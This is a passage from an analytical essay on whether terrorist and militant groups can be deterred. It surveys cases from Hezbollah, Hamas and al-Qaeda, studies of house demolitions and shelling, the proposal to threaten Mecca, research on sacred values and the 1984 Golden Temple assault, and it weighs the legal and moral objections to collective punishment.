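Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000 and relied on the threat of returning in force. For some years Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, kept within a set of unwritten limits. But his men tested those limits in the disputed Shebaa Farms area and met little response, and Israeli leaders stopped repeating their pre-withdrawal warnings. The institute's study concludes that Hezbollah came to believe Israel would tolerate the kidnapping of soldiers. In July 2006 Hezbollah seized two soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war for 34 days. Trager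 and Zagorcheva had judged months earlier that the 1996 understanding was still generally holding.

Nasrallah told a Lebanese television station that August that he would "absolutely not" have ordered the raid had he known it would lead to such a war. Few leaders of highly motivated groups have said so plainly that a believable threat would have stopped them. But he had a reason to say it, since he was addressing people whose homes had been destroyed and who might have thought him reckless. Better evidence is that Hezbollah then avoided another full-scale war with Israel for 17 years, although it was also rearming and, for much of that time, fighting in Syria.

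On 8 October 2023, a day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, Hezbollah opened fire in support. For eleven months it kept most of its fire close to the border and held back most of its long-range missiles, which suggests that it still wanted to avoid a full war. But it was following an old, unwritten limit that depended on Israel's intentions, and the Hamas attack had made Israel much less willing to live with a hostile army on its border. In September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers and radios that Hezbollah had issued to its members, then killed Nasrallah and many of his commanders. It invaded southern Lebanon shortly afterwards.

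A ceasefire took effect in November 2024. When Israel attacked Iran, Hezbollah's patron, for twelve days in June 2025, Hezbollah stayed out. It may have feared destruction, or it may have had too little left to fight with. Israel kept striking targets in Lebanon, so restraint protected Hezbollah less than it had after 1996. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Hezbollah fired on Israel again and provoked another large Israeli campaign. Though much weaker than in 2006, it had knowingly taken the kind of risk that Nasrallah had disowned. Loyalty to Iran probably explains much of this, but a group already under regular attack also has less reason to fear provoking one.

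### Hamas

Hamas seemed to have even more to lose. It had ruled Gaza since 2007, and many Israeli officials believed that responsibility for some two million people had made it cautious. Israel let Qatari money into Gaza and gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, and it could withdraw both. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller Gazan group, in August 2022 and May 2023. Six days before the October attack, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said on the radio that Hamas was very restrained and understood the consequences of further defiance.

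On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the army had wrongly believed that Hamas was deterred and uninterested in a large war.

One explanation is that the leaders who decided on the attack cared little about governing. Khalil al-Hayya, a senior Hamas official, told the *New York Times* a month after the attack that the movement's goal was "not to run Gaza and to bring it water and electricity". By then Israel was destroying Hamas's government, so he had a motive to belittle it. But the small circle that planned the attack told few others about it, so officials who did value their ministries had no chance to object.

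Hamas may also have doubted that it would lose Gaza. It had stayed in power after wars with Israel in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. Minutes of leadership meetings, which Israeli soldiers seized and the *New York Times* reported in 2024, suggest that the planners hoped Iran and Hezbollah would join in. A more believable threat might have worked if that hope was decisive, but if al-Hayya's account is right, no threat to the government of Gaza would have been enough. The surviving evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, and both may be true of different people.

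According to the same minutes, Hamas had avoided smaller clashes to lull Israel, which fits what Trager and Zagorcheva call temporary deterrence. Israeli officials had taken the quiet of 2022 and 2023 as evidence that their threats were working, but Hamas would have stayed just as quiet if it was deceiving them. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for an assault of this kind, which could have helped distinguish deception from successful deterrence, but officers had dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities.

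The result was more mixed with Yasir Arafat, who led the Palestinian Authority and so also had a government to protect. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, he called for a halt to terrorist operations. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks he feared that Western governments would no longer restrain Israel's response, and counts this as deterrence. If so, the deterrence either didn't last or didn't restrain the armed factions, since more Palestinian suicide attackers struck in 2002 than in any other year of the uprising.

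### Al-Qaeda and the Taliban

In 2001 al-Qaeda had a sanctuary in Afghanistan, where its Taliban hosts controlled most of the country. American officials had warned the Taliban that the United States would hold them responsible for further attacks by Osama bin Laden. Some of the people around bin Laden took the danger seriously.

The final report of the 9/11 Commission (2004) describes a dispute among al-Qaeda's leaders in the months before the attacks. Several senior members opposed the operation, partly because they worried about how the Taliban and the United States would react. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, also opposed attacking the United States. He reportedly objected for ideological reasons rather than from fear of retaliation, and would have preferred attacks on Jews. Much of this account comes from the interrogation of prisoners, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the plot's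 main planner, whom the CIA had tortured, so it is weak evidence of anyone's exact motives, though it makes a real disagreement likely.

Noman Benotman, a former leader of a Libyan jihadist group, told the journalists Peter Bergen and Paul Cruickshank that at a meeting in Kandahar in 2000 he urged bin Laden to stop attacking the United States. Bin Laden reportedly answered that he had one more operation under way and could not call it off without demoralising his organisation. If Benotman remembers correctly, bin Laden's concern for his group gave him a reason to attack. Leaders who keep their followers together by promising action may fear doing nothing more than they fear retaliation.

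The Taliban had reason to heed the threat, but they didn't control the decision to attack. Bin Laden valued Afghanistan less than they did, and he seems to have expected a weaker American response. The Taliban could have expelled him, though doing so would have somewhat damaged their standing and their alliance with his fighters, but they couldn't veto a plot that he kept largely secret. They lost Kabul within ten weeks of the attacks and did not regain it until 2021.

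### Relatives as hostages

A state can't punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, but it can threaten to punish his family. It can also threaten to punish his village, in the hope that the neighbours will restrain him. Trager and Zagorcheva mention both options in a footnote but don't pursue them, because they think such threats have a good chance of increasing support for the terrorists. An increase in support, recruits or attacks caused by a threat or punishment is called backlash.

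The best-known story in favour of such threats is also among the least reliable. In the autumn of 1985 militants in Beirut kidnapped four Soviet diplomats and killed one of them. The other three came home about a month later. According to newspapers and popular books, the KGB had seized a relative of a Hezbollah leader, mutilated him and sent the pieces to the kidnappers. No public Soviet record confirms the mutilation. The National Institute for Public Policy writes only that accounts "suggest" the kidnappers feared for their families, and it also mentions a Soviet missile threat against Iran. Even on this version, nobody can tell which threat secured the release. Forcing kidnappers to free hostages is also compellence rather than deterrence, so the case offers little evidence about whether such threats prevent later attacks.

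Britain's experience in Mesopotamia after the First World War is better documented. The Royal Air Force bombed villages to control rebellious tribes, which at first was a cheap way to suppress unrest. As the tribes learned the limits of air power and adapted, the bombing lost some of its effect. In Ireland during the same period, the IRA deliberately provoked British reprisals because the reprisals turned Irish people against Britain and troubled liberal politicians in London.

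Scholars of civil war have theorized that such punishment backfires when it is indiscriminate. A rebel victory would benefit everyone on the rebels' side, whether or not they had fought, so most people prefer to let others take the risk. Selective violence leaves this preference intact because it falls on those who take part, but indiscriminate violence weakens it, because a person who may die at home anyway has less reason to stay there and more reason to seek revenge. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, cites a review that lists over a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective targeting provoked more rebel violence. He thought many of them were inconclusive because they seldom compared places the state had punished with similar places it had not.

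### House demolitions

During the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005, the Israeli army demolished houses for two reasons. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and of people whom Israel suspected of involvement in violence or had detained or convicted for it. Precautionary demolitions cleared houses because of where they stood, for example near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road that settlers used, regardless of what their owners had done.

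Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared the two. They had records of 628 punitive demolitions over the whole period and 1,172 precautionary ones from 2004 and 2005, together with the home district of each of 150 suicide attackers. For each of 16 districts in each month, they modelled the expected number of attackers as

exp(*β* × demolitions in the previous month + other factors + district effect + year effect).

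The district effect accounts for some districts always being more violent than others. Without it, demolitions are correlated with more attacks, but only because violent districts have more of both. The year effect accounts for periods when violence rose or fell everywhere.

For punitive demolitions *β* was about −0.061, so each extra house went with roughly 6% fewer suicide attackers from that district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, about two houses, went with 11.7% fewer. For precautionary demolitions, an increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses, went with 48.7% more attackers. This second result is less secure, because it is statistically significant only when the analysis leaves out Rafah, where the army demolished 619 houses in nine months. Even without Rafah, it isn't significant at the level of individual towns and villages.

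The main alternative explanation for the punitive result is that the arrests, raids and curfews that came with the demolitions caused it. Benmelech and colleagues controlled for curfews and killings, but they had no local data on arrests. The estimate barely changed when they left out the 20 cases in which the army demolished a house in direct response to a recent attack, when other measures would have been most intense. They argue that the timing of the remaining demolitions was close to random, since it depended on how long the army took to identify a suspect and obtain legal approval.

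The fall in suicide attacks also faded after about a month, and demolitions in other districts had no measurable effect. If bombers consistently took their families' losses into account, we would expect a demolition in the next district to deter them too, because the policy applied everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers are short-sighted, or that regularly walking past a ruined house humiliates people into inaction. The evidence is therefore stronger for a brief, local fall in suicide attacks than for a lasting fear for one's family. Israeli officials did report that relatives had contacted the army to stop an attack and save their home, but nobody knows how often this happened.

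The benefit was also small in absolute terms. The average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month, so a 6% reduction means one fewer attacker for roughly every 114 houses. With an average of six or seven residents per house, some 740 people would have lost their homes for each attacker deterred. That number would be lower in the most violent districts, where most demolitions took place. The estimate also excludes any increase in other kinds of attack, which the study could not measure. Israel suspended the policy in 2005, as Israel365 News' *New Study Touts Efficacy of House Demolitions in Deterring Terror* notes, but later resumed it.

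### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall studied a much more brutal practice, Russia's shelling of populated places in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005, and found that violence fell, although most theories predicted a rise. The artillery fired from two bases. The one at Shali, which accounted for 71% of the strikes, fired at random times under a doctrine of "harassment and interdiction", meant to make movement dangerous for rebels. Lyall attributes most of the firing from the other base, Khankala, to drunkenness and accidents.

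This apparent randomness gave him something close to an experiment. Of 147 settlements in range, Russian guns had hit 73 and spared 74. He matched each of 159 strikes with a similar place that had not been shelled, taking account of population, poverty, altitude, nearby garrisons, recent Russian sweeps and earlier rebel attacks. He then counted rebel attacks in both places for 90 days before and 90 days after the strike:

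| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Comparison villages | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the others, which is 24.2% of their earlier level. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a plausible range from 28 to 136. That would have saved about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen, but the shelling also killed at least 265 people.

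The result depends on the shelling having been random. A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubted that it was, based on a limited knowledge of US Army protocol. Lyall's checks are fairly reassuring. None of the eight village characteristics he tested predicted much better than chance whether the Russians would shell a village, and the matching took earlier rebel attacks into account. Rebels might also have moved elsewhere or waited longer than 90 days before attacking, but Lyall replies that most Chechen groups were based in a single village and that custom demanded prompt revenge.

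Even if the estimate is right, it is poor evidence for deterrence. Random fire falls on a village whether or not its people help the rebels, so villagers can't avoid it by refusing to help. Lyall's explanations are that heavy violence ruins rebels' supplies and drives away the people who shelter them, while lighter violence can turn villagers against rebels who can't protect them. Ruined supplies weaken a group without deterring it. Pressure from villagers is closer to deterrence, but they must believe, perhaps wrongly, that the rebels are attracting the shells.

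### Northern Ireland, and Israel as a whole

Studies of whole campaigns have found less support for punishment. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines six British measures between 1969 and 1992. These included a curfew in the Falls Road area of Belfast, internment without trial, the treatment of convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals, and the killing of IRA members at Loughgall and in Gibraltar. The paper uses a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how each measure changed the risk of a new attack, given the time since the last one.

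Backlash explained the results better than deterrence did. Only one measure, Operation Motorman in July 1972, preceded a significant fall in the risk of attack. The army sent a very large force to retake the districts of Belfast and Londonderry that the IRA had closed to the authorities. This deprived the IRA of places to operate from, so the fall probably owes more to denial than to fear. The operation also came ten days after the IRA killed nine people with a series of bombs in Belfast and lost sympathy among its own public.

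In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) used news reports from 1987 to 2004 to classify Israeli actions towards Palestinians as repressive or conciliatory, and as aimed at particular suspects or at Palestinians generally. They then compared the monthly number of these actions with later terrorist attacks. Repression was either unrelated to later attacks or followed by more of them. Conciliation was generally followed by fewer, though this varied between the first uprising, the calmer years of the Oslo peace process and the second uprising. A government may be more willing to make concessions when it already expects violence to fall, so the association doesn't prove that concessions caused the decline. It is consistent with the view that deterrence requires an offer as well as a threat.

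### Why the studies disagree

| Study | State action | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benmelech and colleagues | Punitive demolitions | Suicide attackers from the same district, next month | 11.7% fewer per standard deviation |
| Benmelech and colleagues | Precautionary demolitions | The same | 48.7% more per standard deviation, without Rafah |
| Lyall | Random shelling | Rebel attacks in the same village, next 90 days | 24.2% fewer |
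| LaFree and colleagues | Six British measures | Risk of a new attack in the conflict | Lower after one measure; mostly backlash |
| Dugan and Chenoweth | Repression and conciliation | Terrorist attacks, by month | Repression: no change or more. Conciliation: generally fewer |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The two studies that found punishment effective measured changes near the punished place soon afterwards. The two studies of whole campaigns would also reflect anger in other towns and attacks by people who joined because of what they saw on the news. A demolition could reduce suicide attacks in Nablus for a month and still increase violence elsewhere. Dugan and Chenoweth also grouped many kinds of repression together, so a small effect from one kind could disappear in the average.

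The punishments differed in whether people could avoid them. A Palestinian family had some chance of keeping its house if none of its members took up arms, but a family living beside the Egyptian border in Rafah had no such chance. The contrast within the Israeli data fits the theory that selective punishment works better, which Siroky and Dzutsati note is the view of most scholars and strategists. Lyall's study is an exception, because attacks fell even though nobody could avoid the shelling.

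Scale may explain the exception. Zhukov (2023) argues that repression provokes more resistance until it passes a threshold. Beyond that point, the state inflicts losses faster than the opposition can replace them, and civilians conclude that supporting the opposition is the more dangerous choice, even if they blame the government for most of their suffering. He finds evidence of such a threshold in Chechnya and across countries. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, a territory the size of New Jersey, and by Lyall's figures the war killed at least 15,000 civilians. Britain used far less force in Northern Ireland. If Zhukov is right, extreme repression succeeds in large part by crushing the opposition and terrifying everyone around it, and a government unwilling to go that far may only provoke more resistance.

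None of these studies isolates people who were ready to die for a cause. The data on suicide attackers come closest, but they can't show whether a volunteer held back for his mother's sake, a recruiter chose someone from another family, or an organiser had to postpone the attack.

### Collective punishment

Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids states to punish protected persons for offences they did not personally commit. It also bans collective penalties, measures of intimidation, and reprisals against protected persons or their property. "Protected persons" are, broadly, civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power. Palestinians in the occupied territories are therefore covered, on the prevailing view, but Chechens are not, because they were Russian citizens. In civil wars, the Second Additional Protocol of 1977, to which Russia is a party, bans both collective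 punishments and threats of them. A government can't escape these rules by saying it hoped never to carry out the threat.

A state may lawfully threaten an armed group itself, by warning that it will attack the group's fighters and commanders or remove the group from power, as long as any force it then uses spares civilians as the laws of war require. Much of Israel's pressure on Lebanon in 1996 is hard to defend by this standard, because displacing civilians was part of the plan.

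Israel defends punitive demolitions under Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupier to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials argue that deterring suicide attacks meets that condition. They also rely on an emergency regulation that Britain introduced in Palestine in 1945 and that Israel treats as local law. The Israeli Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to interfere. Human rights organisations reply that destroying a home months after an attack is not a military operation, and that the policy punishes innocent people for someone else's act. Article 33 of the Convention also prohibits measures of intimidation, which would include demolitions if they deter attacks by making other families afraid.

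Apart from the treaties, the moral objection is that threatening a bomber's mother uses her as a means of controlling him, although she may have had no part in his decision and no power to change it. Defenders answer that ordinary punishment also hurts families, as when a man with children goes to prison. But prison would serve its purpose just as well if he had no children, whereas the demolition works only by harming his relatives. Defenders also say that relatives often know about an attack or profit from it. A court can try relatives who did for their own actions, so no collective penalty is needed.

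The strongest defence of the policy is that it saves lives. Many people would accept wrecking one empty house, and compensating its owners, if that were certain to prevent a massacre. But on the average figures above, hundreds of people lose their homes for each suicide attacker deterred, and Lyall's estimate implies nearly four recorded deaths from shelling for every soldier saved. Anyone who justifies such threats by their results has to defend them at those rates and count the later attacks by people the punishment radicalised.

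## Threatening holy places and sacred symbols

Some people would give up their own lives and their families for a religious cause. Threatening a shrine is an attempt to deter even them, by endangering something they might not be willing to lose.

### The proposal to threaten Mecca

Tom Tancredo, a Republican congressman from Colorado, made the best-known proposal of this kind. In July 2005 the host of a Florida radio show asked him how the United States should respond if terrorists attacked several of its cities with nuclear weapons. According to Democracy Now!'s *Rep. Tom Tancredo* (2005), he replied that if extremist Muslims were responsible, "you could take out their holy sites". The host asked whether he meant bombing Mecca, and Tancredo said he did.

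He returned to the idea in 2007 while running for president. According to Salon's *What would Jesus bomb?*, he told people at a breakfast in Osceola, Iowa, that the United States should announce that it would answer such an attack by striking Mecca and Medina. He invited his critics to suggest something better. ADC (2007), an Arab-American civil rights group that condemned the speech, quoted him as saying that "you had better find a deterrent, or you will find an attack".

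A small group with a nuclear bomb may have no territory to lose, and its members may be ready to die. The case for threatening Mecca is that the city can't be moved or hidden, the United States is able to destroy it, and it contains the Kaaba, the cube-shaped building that Muslims face when they pray. If a bomber values the Kaaba highly enough, even a slight risk of losing it could outweigh everything he hopes to gain. *H* would then be so large that *q* could be small in the earlier inequality. In Fox News' *Tancredo Defends Controversial Comments* (2005), Tancredo himself said only that he did not know whether the threat would deter anyone, and that nobody would find out if people were afraid to think about it.

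The threat can work only if the attackers value the shrines more than the attack, think that bombs could destroy them, and expect the United States to carry out the threat. They must also see the destruction as a reason not to attack, rather than as a crime for which they would blame only the United States.

Al-Qaeda's leaders spoke as if the shrines mattered to them. In his 1996 declaration of war, Osama bin Laden complained about American troops in "the land of the two holy places". But zealots have been willing to use violence at those places, even though they may have revered them. In November 1979 several hundred armed men seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, which surrounds the Kaaba, and held out for two weeks against Saudi forces. In July 2016 a suicide bomber killed four guards outside the Prophet's Mosque in Medina.

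The head of Mecca's municipal council, Abdul-Mohsen Al-Sheik, responded in 2007 that neither Tancredo "nor anyone else can strike the Kaaba". The Jerusalem Post's *Mecca mayor condemns US presidential candidate's threat to bomb holy sites* does not report whether Al-Sheik meant that God would prevent it or that no government would dare. The Quran tells of an army with elephants that marched on Mecca and perished when birds pelted it with stones. Someone who expects God to protect the Kaaba like this has no reason to fear an American threat.

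The Kaaba has also been damaged many times in Muslim history. It burned during a siege in 683. In 930 the Qarmatians, a rebel sect, raided Mecca, took the Black Stone from its place in one corner of the building, and kept it for about twenty years. A flood brought down most of the walls in 1630. Each time, Muslims repaired the building and continued to pray towards it. A jihadist who knows this history could therefore believe that America was able to destroy the Kaaba and still expect Islam to survive and Muslims to rebuild it.

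Some supporters of the idea hoped that a strike would destroy Muslims' faith. Media Matters' *KVOR's Johnson indicated support for Tancredo's strategy* (2007) quotes a caller to a Colorado radio show who suggested that destroying Mecca would make Muslims doubt the power of a God who had failed to prevent it. The history of the Kaaba gives this prediction little support, and the argument also undermines deterrence. If Americans thought that destroying Mecca would be useful in itself, they would have a reason to do it whether or not terrorists attacked. Muslims who heard such talk would have less reason to trust that restraint would keep the city safe.

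The American government disowned the threat both times. In 2005 the State Department said that the United States respected Islam and its holy sites, and in 2007 its spokesman called any suggestion of attacking holy sites "absolutely outrageous and reprehensible". Pluralism Project (2007), a Harvard-based archive of religious news, carried a report that Tancredo's rivals for the Republican nomination had also repudiated the threat. Tancredo himself had weakened it after the first outcry by saying that he had been speaking hypothetically and did not advocate such a "draconian" action, according to a newspaper report that Pluralism Project reproduced. But the partial transcript in *Colorado Congressman Tom Tancredo is a Threat to National Security* shows that he had said on the radio that the United States might have to carry out such threats after an attack.

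### A hostage that belongs to everyone

Even a believable threat could backfire. In *Deterrence and the Bush Doctrine*, written before the invasion of Iraq, the historian Juan Cole discussed earlier American talk of bombing Mecca. He argued that al-Qaeda hoped its attacks would goad the United States into alienating the entire Muslim world, which would make governments friendly to Washington easier to overthrow. Bombing Mecca would have served this plan better than almost anything else America could have done.

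The earlier inequality can take account of this. Let *S* be the value that the attacker places on the shrine, and *G* the value to him of the outrage that would follow its destruction. The net loss that he expects from retaliation is then *S* − *G*, and he holds back only when

(*q* − *r*) × (*S* − *G*) > *p* × *B*.

If he thinks the recruits and revolutions would be worth more than the building, *S* − *G* is negative, and making the threat more credible gives him a stronger reason to attack. Much depends on whom he expects people to blame. An attacker who simply wants the Kaaba to exist should hold back to save it, no matter who would be guilty of destroying it. But if he cares mainly about doing his own religious duty, or about what other Muslims think of him, he can reason that the sin and the shame would belong to America.

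The threat is also aimed at the wrong people. Zogby (2005), in *Stupid, Brazen, and Uncivilized*, objected that Mecca is the holiest city of more than a billion people, and that threatening it would help extremists. Nearly all of those people have attacked nobody and could not prevent an attack if they tried, so the threat shares the moral defect of collective punishment. It is also badly designed. Tancredo would have retaliated for a nuclear attack by any extremist Muslims, so a single cell could bring about the loss of a shrine that belongs to all Muslims. A sect that despised the shrine could do the same, as could an outsider who framed Muslims for an attack.

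Tancredo told Fox News that the best way to prevent a catastrophe was to enlist moderate Muslims. Moderates have information that a government needs, and a threat might frighten some of them into watching their neighbours more closely. But they would also learn from it that their loyalty could not protect what they loved most. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Does Nuclear Deterrence Apply in the Age of Terrorism?* gives a threat to the mosques of Mecca as an example of a "very stupid, counterproductive thing to do". The essay contrasts al-Qaeda with Hamas and Hezbollah, which live among communities they care about to some degree and may therefore be open to indirect pressure.

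### Sacred values and devoted actors

Tancredo assumed that people who love a shrine will give something up to keep it safe. Research on sacred values casts some doubt on this. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money, safety or other material goods. People can also hold non-religious values this way, such as democracy, national sovereignty or the presumption of innocence. Researchers usually identify sacred values by offering a trade. Some studies offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burn it, so that no one would ever read the words. Anyone who still refused was probably not weighing gains against losses in the ordinary way.

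The theory of the devoted actor combines sacred values with identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that the group's fate feels like one's own. Researchers measure fusion by showing people a small circle labelled "Me" and a large one for the group, and asking which degree of overlap describes them best. Those who choose complete overlap tend to think and behave differently from others. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reviews two decades of this research and argues that sacred values and fusion each make people more willing to sacrifice themselves, and that the two together have the greatest effect. He uses the term "devoted actors" for people who have both.

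Atran and his colleagues later added spiritual strength and trust to their model. Fighters for Islamic State and for its enemy the PKK, a secular Kurdish group, told them that material strength was irrelevant and that only spiritual strength mattered, by which they meant courage and the depth of their belief in their cause. The fighters also talked a great deal about trust. In the resulting model, people who are fused with a group or value see their side as spiritually strong, which increases their trust in it and makes them more willing to make great sacrifices.

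Atran claims that devoted actors can be impervious to deterrence because of their sacred values. They hold on to these values under social pressure, care about them no less when they are far away in time or space, and overlook opportunities to back out. They also feel strongly about these values and act on them without much regard to the risks.

A threat against a shrine could deter a bomber who holds it sacred, since he should refuse to exchange it for a military success. But people who follow moral rules do not always try to bring about the best outcome for what the rules protect. A man may think he is forbidden to damage a mosque, and obliged to fight anyone who does, without thinking he must obey a blackmailer who threatens to damage it. The threat deters him only if he believes he should hold back to save the shrine. If he sees the threat as an insult to the shrine, he may think it his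 duty to fight harder.

### Offers that made people angrier

The best-known experiments on sacred values took place in the West Bank and Gaza. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They asked for reactions to hypothetical peace deals. A third of each group, chosen at random, saw a deal that required a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments. One from each pair was as follows:

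| Group | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
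| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers separated people who merely disliked the compromise from those who ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. The second group, the "moral absolutists", made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

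Settlers and students who merely disliked the compromise objected less when the deal included a benefit, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists in all three groups, the benefit increased anger and support for violence against the deal. In two of the experiments the benefit was a life free from the other side's violence rather than money, so a dislike of bribes does not fully explain the reaction.

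Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half, and the odds of strong support for a violent response among settlers by three quarters. Among refugees, they cut the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack by about half. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so the absolutists were apparently responding to the gesture itself. One comparison among the settlers is weaker evidence than the rest, because it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance even with a one-sided test, which makes that standard easier to meet.

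Atran also put such deals to leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, grew angry when he heard that American aid would be part of one, but said that an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important "as a beginning". Israeli leaders said they could live with a divided Jerusalem if the major Palestinian groups sincerely accepted Israel's right to exist. These answers suggest that people can sometimes keep a sacred value in principle while bending in practice if an opponent shows respect for it, whereas a threat to bomb a shrine shows contempt. Atran acknowledges that leaders who say such things may be posturing.

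### Fighters, prisoners and brain scans

Researchers later studied people closer to real violence. In two Moroccan neighbourhoods that had produced jihadist bombers, about a third of the sampled residents counted as devoted actors, meaning that they held the strict application of Islamic law sacred and were fused with a close group of Islamist comrades. They were the only residents who were, on average, more willing than not to make costly sacrifices for Islamic law. In a survey of 500 people in Gaza in January 2025, after fifteen months of war, about a fifth showed a similar pattern. The equivalent figure for democracy was only 12% in Spain, and those Spaniards were most willing to make sacrifices after researchers had reminded them of terrorist threats. In Taiwan it was 49%, but that sample consisted of reservists, emergency workers and others who would be directly involved in an invasion.

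When Atran's team asked fighters for Islamic State and the PKK to imagine that their comrades had given up their shared values, the most devoted chose the values over the comrades. Jihadists in 35 Spanish prisons remained just as attached to their group and its values after years inside, while members of violent street gangs became less attached to theirs. A threat to break up an organisation may therefore have less effect on devoted actors than a threat to what it stands for, if a state has some way to make such a threat.

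The research team also scanned the brains of Moroccan immigrants in Spain who supported armed jihad, and of supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. When these men considered their sacred values rather than other values, brain areas associated with weighing costs and benefits were less active, and areas linked to following rules were more active. They were also more willing to make sacrifices over violations of sacred values, such as caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad, than over lesser offences, such as women refusing the veil. A strike on Mecca would be a far greater violation than a cartoon. But each study scanned only a few dozen men, and activity in a brain region is weak evidence of how someone reasons.

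In Iran, international sanctions against the nuclear programme led some people, mostly rural and religious supporters of the regime, to support the programme more strongly, as a sacred mission. Sanctions impose costs, so this case is closer to deterrence than the peace-deal experiments are. But the effect was limited to part of the population, and ordinary supporters do not decide nuclear policy.

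Critics of the theory call these values "pseudo-sacred". In laboratory studies, mostly with North American students, people who first refused a trade often accepted it when the stakes rose, for example when it would save many lives. Ginges and colleagues replied by studying people whose own homes and politics were at issue, and Atran adds that fighters have died for such values. Both sides may be right about different people. If some self-declared absolutists compromise when the stakes are high enough, an extreme threat could move them too.

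The theory also risks becoming circular. When someone compromises, a researcher can conclude that the value was never sacred, much as an analyst can reclassify a group after a threat has failed. Some later studies used fusion with a value as a stand-in for sacred values instead of testing them separately. Atran does not present the theory as a model of how leaders make strategic decisions, although leaders are usually the people a state needs to deter.

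Most of these studies tested offers, or asked people how willing they would be to fight. None tested a threat like Tancredo's, in which a committed militant is told that his holy place will survive only if he holds back. In the peace-deal experiments, the closest finding is that people will consider giving up one sacred claim when their opponents give up another. A threat to Mecca would also set one sacred thing against another, but an enemy would be forcing the choice on the militant and everyone who shares his religion. The research gives reasons to expect anger, but it does not show how often that anger would outweigh fear for the shrine.

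### The assault on the Golden Temple

The Indian army's attack on the Golden Temple in Amritsar shows what can happen when a state damages a holy place. Jarnail Singh Bhindranwale, a militant Sikh preacher, had fortified part of the temple complex, the holiest place in Sikhism. On the night of 5 June 1984 the army went in to remove him. It had chosen a week when pilgrims were gathering to commemorate the death of the guru who built the temple. Tanks shelled the Akal Takht, the seat of Sikh religious authority, and left much of it in ruins. Bhindranwale died there. The government put the dead at 83 soldiers and 493 others, but many unofficial estimates are far higher.

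More than 2,000 Sikh soldiers mutinied within days. Khushwant Singh, a writer and member of parliament who had opposed Bhindranwale, returned a national honour in protest. On 31 October two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards shot her dead. Mobs then killed about 3,000 Sikhs, most of them in Delhi. In June 1985 Sikh militants based in Canada destroyed an Air India airliner over the Atlantic, killing 329 people. More than 20,000 people died in the insurgency in Punjab before the police suppressed it in the early 1990s.

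The attack on the temple was only one cause of all this. Violence in Punjab had been growing before June 1984, and the massacres of November gave Sikhs a separate reason for revenge. But the mutinies came before the massacres, and there is little doubt that the bodyguards were avenging the attack. The government also had a better excuse than a government retaliating against Mecca would have, since armed men were using the temple as a fortress. If Sikhs who disliked Bhindranwale did not accept that excuse, Muslims who detested al-Qaeda would hardly accept the destruction of Mecca as an answer to a crime committed on another continent.

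Even so, this was an attack, not a deterrent threat. Indira Gandhi's government was trying to capture a stronghold, not to punish Sikhs by destroying something they loved, and it did not offer to spare the temple in return for peace. The case therefore can't show whether a threat would have restrained Bhindranwale, but it does show the harm a state may suffer for carrying one out. In Trager and Zagorcheva's account, deterrence requires that the state be better off punishing an attack than letting it pass, so the prospect of great harm to the state also makes its threat harder to believe.

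Militants later occupied the temple again. Knowing what had happened in 1984, they either cared less about the building than about their campaign or thought the government would not dare repeat the assault. In May 1988 the security forces surrounded the complex, cut off its water and electricity, and used snipers instead of tanks. Most of the militants surrendered after about ten days, with little damage to the shrine. The state gained more by visibly protecting the temple than it had by shelling it. Reporters saw that the men inside had fouled the shrine, and the militants lost much of the sympathy that the earlier assault had won them.

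### Cultural property and the threat to Iran

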